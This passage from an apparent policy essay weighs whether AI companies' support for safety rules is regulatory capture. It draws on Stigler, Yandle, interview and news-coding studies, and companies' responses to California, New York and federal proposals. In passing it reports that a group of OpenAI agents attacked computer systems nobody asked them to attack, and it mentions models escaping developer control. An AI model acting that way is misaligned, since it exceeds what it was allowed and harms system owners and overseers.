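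Stigler also tested the idea on trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, he found that weight limits were stricter where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks threatened railroads most. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The link with road quality could also mean that states were protecting their highways. For six-wheel trucks, though, road quality had no clear effect, and the length of rail journeys had the clearest effect of the three factors.

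Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a referendum. But voters can't decide every issue that way, so they elect representatives and give them wide discretion. Refiners watch what those representatives do about oil much more closely than drivers do.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now identify him with it. An assessment in ProMarket fifty years later argues that he also claimed too much, and singles out his phrase "as a rule". Another economist, Sam Peltzman, prefers a milder version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that even a rule that improves health or safety can reduce competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine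 is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can, and many small American banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Stigler's theory barely accounts for people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints his conclusion that industry and labor want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses.

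Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains the names in its title. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because legal shops competed with their moonshine. A legislator who could hardly vote for a law to enrich bootleggers could easily vote with the Baptists. Yandle later wrote that durable social regulation "evolves when it is demanded by both of two distinctly different groups", as quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014).

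Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists against AI regulation in 2023, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. This version of the capture objection is harder to answer than the one PauseAI dealt with, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. PauseAI and Yudkowsky and Soares showed that people with nothing to sell were warning about AI first, but in Yandle's story the Baptists are so useful to the bootleggers because they have nothing to sell.

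But the story doesn't show whether the rule was good. Closing the shops on Sunday might have reduced drunkenness or increased it, and we couldn't learn which from the fact that bootleggers were pleased. The same kind of alliance can form against a rule. Some programmers sincerely believe that everyone should be able to download and study AI models, and Meta, which gave its models away, had a commercial reason to agree with them.

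### What a fixed cost does to a small company

The simplest way a safety rule could help large companies is through its cost. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, write reports and pay an outside auditor, at a cost of $1 million a year regardless of the developer's size. The table shows that cost as a share of the developer's budget, with and without an exemption for small developers. The numbers are illustrative.

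| Developer's yearly budget | Everyone must comply | Developers under $10 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | Nothing |
| $9 million | 11% | Nothing |
| $11 million | 9% | 9% |
| $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the law costs the smallest developer a fifth of its budget and the largest a very small share. An exemption removes that cost for the smallest developer and gives it a slight advantage over larger rivals, but shifts the problem to the company with $9 million, which now has a reason to stay small.

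If the law applies only to the largest models, the cost of complying should do little to protect the leading companies from competition, because anyone who can spend $1 billion on a model can afford another $1 million to test it. This is a fairly good answer to the fear that safety rules would crush startups.

It is a weaker answer to the fear of licensing. An official can refuse a license or take two years to grant it, and the Civil Aeronautics Board kept airlines out by withholding permission, not by charging high fees. A startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI's most advanced models would still need a license, even if the law exempted many small developers.

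Thresholds can also become outdated. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and that amount costs $100 million when the law passes. If the price of computing halves every year, the same amount costs $12.5 million three years later, and the law starts to cover companies that legislators meant to exempt. Meanwhile, better methods may let somebody train a dangerous model with less computing than the law covers. Raising the threshold would help exempt those companies, but it would also make it easier to train a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

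The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, for instance once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. This would suit risks from a company's behavior, such as careless handling of its secrets, but would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

A law's exemption for small companies doesn't prove that industry had no influence on it. Stigler noticed that small firms often gain more from politics than their size would suggest. Under oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

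### When weak rules count as capture

Stigler had in mind companies that wanted more regulation. Later scholars also count cases in which an industry gets the government to regulate too little or not to enforce existing rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as captured only if industry influence produced it and it goes against the public interest, so a good law that companies helped to write doesn't count.

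This definition makes capture hard to diagnose, because people must first agree on what the public interest is. Suppose OpenAI obtains a licensing system and makes a fortune from it. The public may still benefit overall if advanced AI could kill everyone and licensing makes that much less likely. If the danger is imaginary, the public is harmed by a monopoly and gets nothing in return. So the capture objection to strict rules partly depends on whether the danger is real, which is what explainers spent most of their time arguing about. The complaint about weak rules depends on it much less, since a law against biased hiring software can be too weak whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

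Other writers define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who includes any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition covers groups other than AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture can happen without corruption, and warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies all have reasons to use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI. Doctors might sincerely argue, for example, that only a doctor should be allowed to read a scan, which would also protect their incomes.

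### Seventeen interviews

Wei and his coauthors wanted to know what AI policy experts thought companies were trying to do. Wei conducted 17 online interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and he kept the experts anonymous so that they could talk in more depth about how policy gets made. They included one current and one former congressional staffer, several academics, people from American think tanks and advocacy groups, and four people from Europe. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

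Wei showed each expert a list of ways that companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table lists the most common answers.

| Kind of influence | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings, at dinners and through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or supply the researchers officials listen to | 10 |
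| Information management | Withhold facts, or release only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists through sponsorship, events and friendships | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the kind of influence that critics of extinction warnings usually have in mind, but none of the examples that Wei and colleagues report is a warning of extinction. The 15 out of 17 figure is therefore weaker support for those critics than it sounds. The experts mostly described companies telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, that safety comes at the expense of innovation, or that open models drive economic growth. Companies also offered their own voluntary rules as a model for legislation, and pushed for laws about particular uses of AI instead of the general-purpose systems they sell.

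One expert, an AI ethics researcher, thought the attention given to generated text and pictures let companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and military uses. In this case, one present harm distracted from others. Another expert mentioned workshops at which companies help officials decide which risks are important. A company could use such a workshop to talk about superintelligence, but the expert didn't say that any had.

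An expert at a technical research organization said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and say that the people who actually build AI aren't afraid of it. This is the opposite of what Merchant accused executives of doing.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak or prevent it. One said that companies had tried to weaken the European AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for its stricter rules. Raising a threshold that protects small developers can exempt large ones too. Another expert worried that companies would shift legal duties from a model's developers to its users. This could burden small businesses even under a law with a generous exemption. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety had proposed a liability rule to stop developers from doing something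 similar.

Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. An economist said that worries about barriers to entry don't apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars, much as the last row of the compliance table suggests. A think tank executive said companies weren't yet trying to shut out competitors because they hadn't made their products profitable. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is a poor guide to late 2026, after Anthropic's share sale.

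The former congressional staffer described how a moat could work without a license. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. In our example, if testing becomes compulsory, a developer that already spends $1 million on it pays nothing more, while its less careful rival has to spend another $1 million. But the public might want the rival to test its models too. Such a law benefits the company whether or not it benefits anyone else, so the company's support alone doesn't show that the law is a case of capture.

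The experts disagreed about why companies ask for regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another thought that people with more selfish aims can take over a position that others in industry hold sincerely, which is roughly Yandle's theory applied within a single industry. Wei and his coauthors add that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

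Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy had already been captured, although many disliked how much influence companies had. Wei and his coauthors warn against claiming that it has been captured. Their experts named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly all of the interviews, so there was no agreed standard for judging whether a policy had been captured.

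The study has obvious limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. They didn't choose the experts at random, they asked only about harmful influence, and nobody was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. They ruled out model developers, which makes sense in a study of those developers' lobbying, but this also excluded founders of small AI companies, who would be among the first to notice a rule that kept them from competing. Wei's choice of experts may therefore explain some of the tilt toward weak rules. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which received money from Open Philanthropy, and gifts to RAND paid for the study. A critic who distrusts that network might want someone else to repeat the interviews.

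### A hundred news articles

In May 2026, Birhane and colleagues published a much larger catalog of how companies influence AI regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political contributions to sponsoring research and retaliating against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles.

The team drew 25 articles at random from 100 stories about capture that researchers had been sharing for months in a private forum. Another 75 articles were Reuters reports from around the time of the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the European AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only two (3%) of the Reuters ones. We'd expect people who collect stories about capture to choose more that involve lobbying, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news.

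Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44, and had no mechanisms in common on 35. They then discussed their differences until they agreed or dropped the instance. This method is legitimate, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might well have reached a different total from 249.

The coders also recorded the justifications people gave for the companies' conduct, which appeared in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. The national interest came third, usually as a warning about falling behind other countries, and competitiveness came fourth with 12. The remaining seven justifications included claims that rules are inconsistent, that lawmakers don't understand technology, and that companies can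 regulate themselves.

Existential risk does not have its own category among the 11 justifications. The lack of one is quite informative for the British summit, which emphasized existential risk. If companies had regularly cited extinction to justify what they wanted, reporters covering the summit would have had ample opportunity to write about it.

But a count of zero probably doesn't mean that nobody mentioned extinction. The coders wrote down justifications in their own words and grouped them afterwards, so a rare one might not have got its own group. They were also looking for arguments that excuse industry's behavior, which are mostly arguments against regulation, and an executive who asks for a license is making a different kind of argument. A coder who agreed with Merchant could also have recorded a warning of extinction as "hyping technologies", one of the 27 mechanisms, which covers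 speculative claims about what AI can do. Birhane and colleagues have no separate category for such warnings, so we can't check.

The researchers acknowledge that their counts of news stories don't measure how much capture occurs, that the study can't show whether any mechanism changed a law, and that Reuters' reporting habits may have affected the results. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. A count of news stories can't establish that, though readers may agree with it for other reasons.

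Some of the conduct they count also falls outside the definition of capture that Wei and his coauthors use. Disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, including those on privacy and copyright, were among the most frequent mechanisms, but a company that breaks a copyright law hasn't influenced the law by doing so.

### Is safety regulation especially easy to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in August 2025 that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. According to the abstract, as reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, he defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and he complains that only a few writers had tried to raise the alarm. According to the site's summary, he argues that capture could entrench incumbents, reduce competition, and create unjust barriers for smaller developers, and he finds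 existing proposals to prevent it inadequate.

*Law Proofing the Future* credits Metcalf with three reasons why AI and other high-tech industries are so exposed to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. For example, an official who has to write a test for a new model needs someone to explain the model, and the people who understand it best work for the company that made it. The official may not learn enough to disagree with them before the next model is released.

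These are good reasons to worry, but they apply just as much to rules about bias or privacy, where companies also hold the data and the expertise. To show that safety rules are especially easy to capture, we need a reason specific to safety. One possible reason is popularity. Longterm Wiki's summary mentions surveys in which 62% to 79% of people supported regulating AI, and a popular cause attracts many sincere supporters, the "Baptists" of the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory. Another is that nobody can easily tell whether a rule against catastrophe is working. If hiring software remains biased after a law passes, an auditor can measure the bias. If no catastrophe occurs, the rule may have worked or may never have been needed, so a useless rule that suits OpenAI could survive for years.

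The same difficulty could just as easily hide a rule that is too weak. A company that wanted light regulation might welcome a safety test that its models always pass. Metcalf's argument therefore gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about capture as well, since they have the most to lose from such a test.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies deploy technologies that are supposed to protect the public and use them to weaken or get around oversight. This is some of the most direct research on companies using "safety" against regulation. However, it concerns technical products and methods, including ones for privacy and fairness, which a company can advertise without mentioning existential risk.

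### Moats or weak rules?

The research on AI policy gives considerably more support to Whittaker's fear that companies would talk their way out of regulation altogether than to Andreessen's fear of rules so burdensome that only a cartel could comply. The experts in 2024 mostly worried about weak regulation, and the justifications in the news articles were mostly arguments for less regulation.

Neither study found companies citing extinction risk to get what they wanted. This counts against the view that the warnings are the industry's main political tool, since an industry that wants light regulation has easier arguments to make. Officials can also change their emphasis. Birhane and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, was explicitly advocating deregulation by October 2025.

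Andreessen's version, in which regulation creates a cartel, remains possible. Stigler could look back on 33 years of airline licensing, but in early 2024 there was no AI license to study. To test for a cartel, a researcher would need to count the companies that entered the market before and after one place introduced strict rules and compare the result with a similar place that hadn't, since interviews about what companies want can't replace that comparison.

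People who accuse others of capture may have interests of their own. Wei and his coauthors question the sincerity of some accusations, including statements by Andreessen and Yann LeCun. They also cite a study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped legitimize deregulating the city's ride-for-hire business. An investor in AI startups who warns of capture may be right about licensing, but he stands to gain if legislators respond by passing nothing.

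## What AI companies did when laws were proposed

A company risks very little by asking for regulation. Its response to a bill is a better test of its motives, because a bill sets thresholds and penalties, and a company that dislikes it has to oppose it publicly or lobby against it privately. By December 2026 the leading AI companies had responded to enough bills for us to compare three explanations of their conduct.

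If AI companies wanted barriers against smaller rivals, they would likely have supported bills that were expensive for small developers and resisted exemptions. If they wanted no rules, they would likely have praised regulation in general but opposed each bill. If the companies differed from one another, they would likely have split over the same bill, with each staying on roughly the same side from year to year.

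### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said a new law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers. IBM's Christina Montgomery, another witness, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

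Congress never passed a licensing law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models. This counts against the view that he wanted licensing to keep out competitors, since OpenAI had a much bigger business to protect in 2025 than in 2023. It fits better with the view that OpenAI liked the idea of regulation until it seemed likely to slow the company's own releases, though the change of president had also made licensing much less popular in Washington.

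In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, based on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. The Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some officials wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI argued in a paper to officials that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although customers might use it in risky ways. On that view, most of the duties would fall on the customer. The version the European Parliament approved that June gave developers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, and TIME found that it included several changes OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments.

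Critics often cite this as proof that Altman was asking for rules in Washington while fighting them in Brussels. The timing weakens that claim, because OpenAI sent its paper in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out and eight months before the hearing. But Altman's remark in May 2023 about leaving Europe, which he took back within days, suggests that he still had objections to the law.

Small companies fought the Act as well. Mistral, a French startup, lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, and the French government supported it. The final law put extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that caused problems in Washington three years later. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is a rough measure of a model's size and cost.

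### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, plus expensive modifications of those models. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

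The bill addressed the kind of danger described in the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm cosponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. If executives had signed the statement to obtain regulation, the bill was a chance to obtain it.

OpenAI opposed the California bill, arguing that Congress should deal with such risks and that the bill might drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta complained that it would discourage developers from giving models away. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it when lawmakers proposed it.

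Anthropic first asked for large changes to the bill. It wanted to drop a planned state agency and concentrate penalties on companies whose negligence had caused harm, instead of letting officials judge companies' plans beforehand. After legislators made many of these changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. That was the most favorable response from any leading lab except Elon Musk's xAI. Musk said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, which would have covered xAI's largest models. He was also suing OpenAI, so he may have welcomed rules that applied to it.

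The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups, although hardly any startup could reach the bill's threshold of spending $100 million on a model. Its better argument was that startups build on models that larger companies release for free, and that a company afraid of lawsuits might stop releasing them. The firm had also invested in Mistral and xAI, both of which could plausibly have crossed the threshold.

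SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, a threshold that was supposed to protect startups. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his reasons was that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

The companies' opposition doesn't show whether they wanted barriers to competition, because a company seeking protection from startups has no reason to support a law that exempts startups. It is better evidence against the idea that executives warned of extinction to get laws passed, since most of the big companies whose leaders had signed the statement tried to stop a proposed law about catastrophe.

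### Transparency laws and a super PAC

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require anyone to get a license or hire an auditor.

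Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his earlier veto. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier. OpenAI did not take a side, but it asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European commitments they had already made. Meta called the law a positive step after the signing.

Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 required, so a cynic could say it was asking for a law that would burden only its rivals. The former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed had described that strategy. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published safety frameworks by then, so the advantage can't have been large.

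New York's RAISE Act was tougher when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, forbade developers to release one that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Amodei later cited SB 53 and the RAISE Act as early templates for regulation, according to Quartz.

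The weaker a law was, the more companies supported it, as we would expect if they wanted as few rules as possible. But a company might also sincerely believe that legislators should start with disclosure requirements while they know so little about the technology.

Companies and their executives also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), was founded in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its founding donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said Brockman was giving his own money. The group wanted one national policy on AI instead of differing state laws. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own PACs.

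Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In 2025, Amodei had publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI had asked the White House that spring to shield companies from state rules.

The table separates what companies said about regulation in general from what they did about particular bills.

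| Company | Regulation in general | Specific binding bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for licenses in 2023 and called required approval "disastrous" in 2025; asked for shared limits on superintelligence in 2026 | Sought to narrow the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; took no side on SB 53; welcomed the weakened RAISE Act |
| Anthropic | Has long asked for risk assessments; in 2026 asked for government power to block models | Lukewarm on SB 1047 after changes; endorsed SB 53; welcomed the weakened RAISE Act; drafted its own federal bill |
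| Google | The head of Google DeepMind backed a slower pace and a global pact in 2026 | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Has mostly warned against rules that would restrict open models | Opposed SB 1047; called SB 53 a positive step once it was law |
| Musk's xAI | Musk has called for oversight for years and backed a slower pace in 2026 | Musk supported SB 1047 |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Wants rules for harmful uses of AI, not for developing models | Opposed SB 1047; funded the campaign against state laws |

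No legislature had proposed a bill that would have put heavy costs on small developers, so none of these companies had the chance to support one. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI and Google mostly behaved as if they wanted few rules. Anthropic was consistently more favorable to binding laws than OpenAI and spent money to support that position, so the companies do seem to differ. They also have different interests. For instance, Meta gave models away, while Anthropic marketed itself to customers as the careful company.

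### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

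This was close to what Altman had proposed in 2023, except that Congress hadn't written any rules for it. Officials could effectively hold back a model, and no statute set out how a company could qualify. At first the system hurt one of the leading companies that licensing is supposed to protect, keeping it from selling its best products for almost three weeks. Licensing could still protect those companies later. A company with lawyers and connections in Washington will find it easier to deal with an unwritten system than a startup will, and those connections matter more when officials have more discretion.

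### Calls for a slowdown, and a lawsuit

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did.

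*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Trump and Congress were not rushing to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". At the White House on 29 September, the labs signed an accord that relied on them to police themselves.

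On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law even if they mean well, and subscribers who pay the same price for slower improvement are worse off. But executives can publicly agree that a slowdown would be a good idea without agreeing to carry it out.

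Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work needn't wait for a waiver.

American antitrust law is much more lenient toward companies that ask for a statute together than toward companies that make a private deal. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not broken antitrust law when they campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers. It has generally protected joint lobbying since, even when the lobbyists want to harm their competitors. Companies that fear AI's risks but can't safely agree among themselves to slow down therefore have a good reason to ask Congress to require it. So do companies that want a cartel, because a statute would bind everybody and nobody could sue them for obeying it.

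The slowdown could also raise the labs' profits without keeping out startups. If each lab spends billions of dollars mainly because the others do, all of them might make more money by spending less. Stigler's airlines and truckers don't fit this case very well, because the companies would be asking for protection from one another.

### Anthropic's confidential bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it had been promoting the underlying ideas since June. That month, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. The draft bill is some of the best evidence of what Anthropic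 wanted, because the company wrote it for legislators and didn't expect the public to read it.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would check the leading labs and their models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

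Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. The lab would pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

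To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Anthropic's bill would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

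Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks from models that escape containment or do AI research. He suspected that the rest of it came from the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year. A company that had just lost access to its own market by official order might well want a judge to approve the next order. That motive is understandable, but it is still self-protection against regulators.

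Sacks objected that the same draft would regulate too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his complaint that the bill counted a model as frontier AI at 10^25 operations and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By late November he said this threshold was about 100 times too low because the leading models used around 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

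We can roughly estimate how much of a burden this might be. An Nvidia H100, no longer the company's newest chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The table below shows roughly what training runs of different sizes cost if a company rents these chips for $2 an hour each. The last column uses the illustrative $1 million compliance cost from the earlier discussion of fixed costs.

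| Operations | Cost of training | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 7% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 0.7% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.07% |

A startup could raise $14 million fairly easily, so Sacks had a point about the number. A threshold of 10^25 could cover companies that aren't giants, and more of them as computing got cheaper. SB 53 avoids much of this problem with its revenue test.

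Bullock's criticism and Sacks's are hard to combine, though. If auditors competed to offer cheap audits that found nothing, the fixed costs would be too small to be much of a barrier to startups. If the audits were expensive enough to keep startups out, they would probably be more demanding than Bullock feared. A very low threshold with very light duties would mostly produce paperwork, which would do little to shield Anthropic from competition or to protect anyone else.

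Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft bill left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas like those in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that people don't put everything they want into a first draft, but thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a starting point.

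### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which said that a federal law should include at least risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Under the proposal, the government could also block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

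He also seems to have changed his position on state laws, since the company's draft had taken a different one six weeks earlier. He now wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both.

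The same day, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence could outstrip people, and for labs to prove their safeguards before each new step. That day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. None of these proposals, including Amodei's plan, was a bill.

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models businesses were making. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

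Read as regulatory capture, the plan suits Anthropic very well. The company was ahead of its rivals and had sold its shares to the public only 11 days earlier. It already had evaluators inside its offices, so a law would make other companies take on a burden it had accepted by choice. A slower race would give it longer to earn money from each model before paying for the next. Amodei also asked Congress for a law when Congress showed little sign of passing one, and a company can look responsible by asking for rules it doesn't expect to get. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

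On the other reading, Amodei meant it, and several parts of the plan would be strange choices for a company that wanted protection. Companies usually want one national rule, but he invited states to add their own. They often want a law that shields them from lawsuits if they comply, but he rejected that. Five months after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, he asked for it to have the power to block models. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though it could have published the essay without doing so.

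The speed limit is also a poor way to protect a leader. Suppose each new generation of models takes four months to develop, and a rival is four months, or one generation, behind. If a three-month wait stretches every generation to seven months, the same four-month gap is only about 0.6 of a generation. (This assumes that other work on the next model stops during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.) If the wait applied only to the most advanced models, a rival working on weaker ones could catch up completely. A license that officials could refuse to newcomers would protect Anthropic much better.

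On balance, the text of the November plan fits sincere worry better than a plot to shut out startups. But the size threshold could cause most of the harm Sacks described, whatever Amodei intended. The October draft also shows that Anthropic can lobby for much weaker rules than its chief executive's essays propose. Until Anthropic puts the November ideas into a bill, legislators have only the October draft.

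### Who calls it capture

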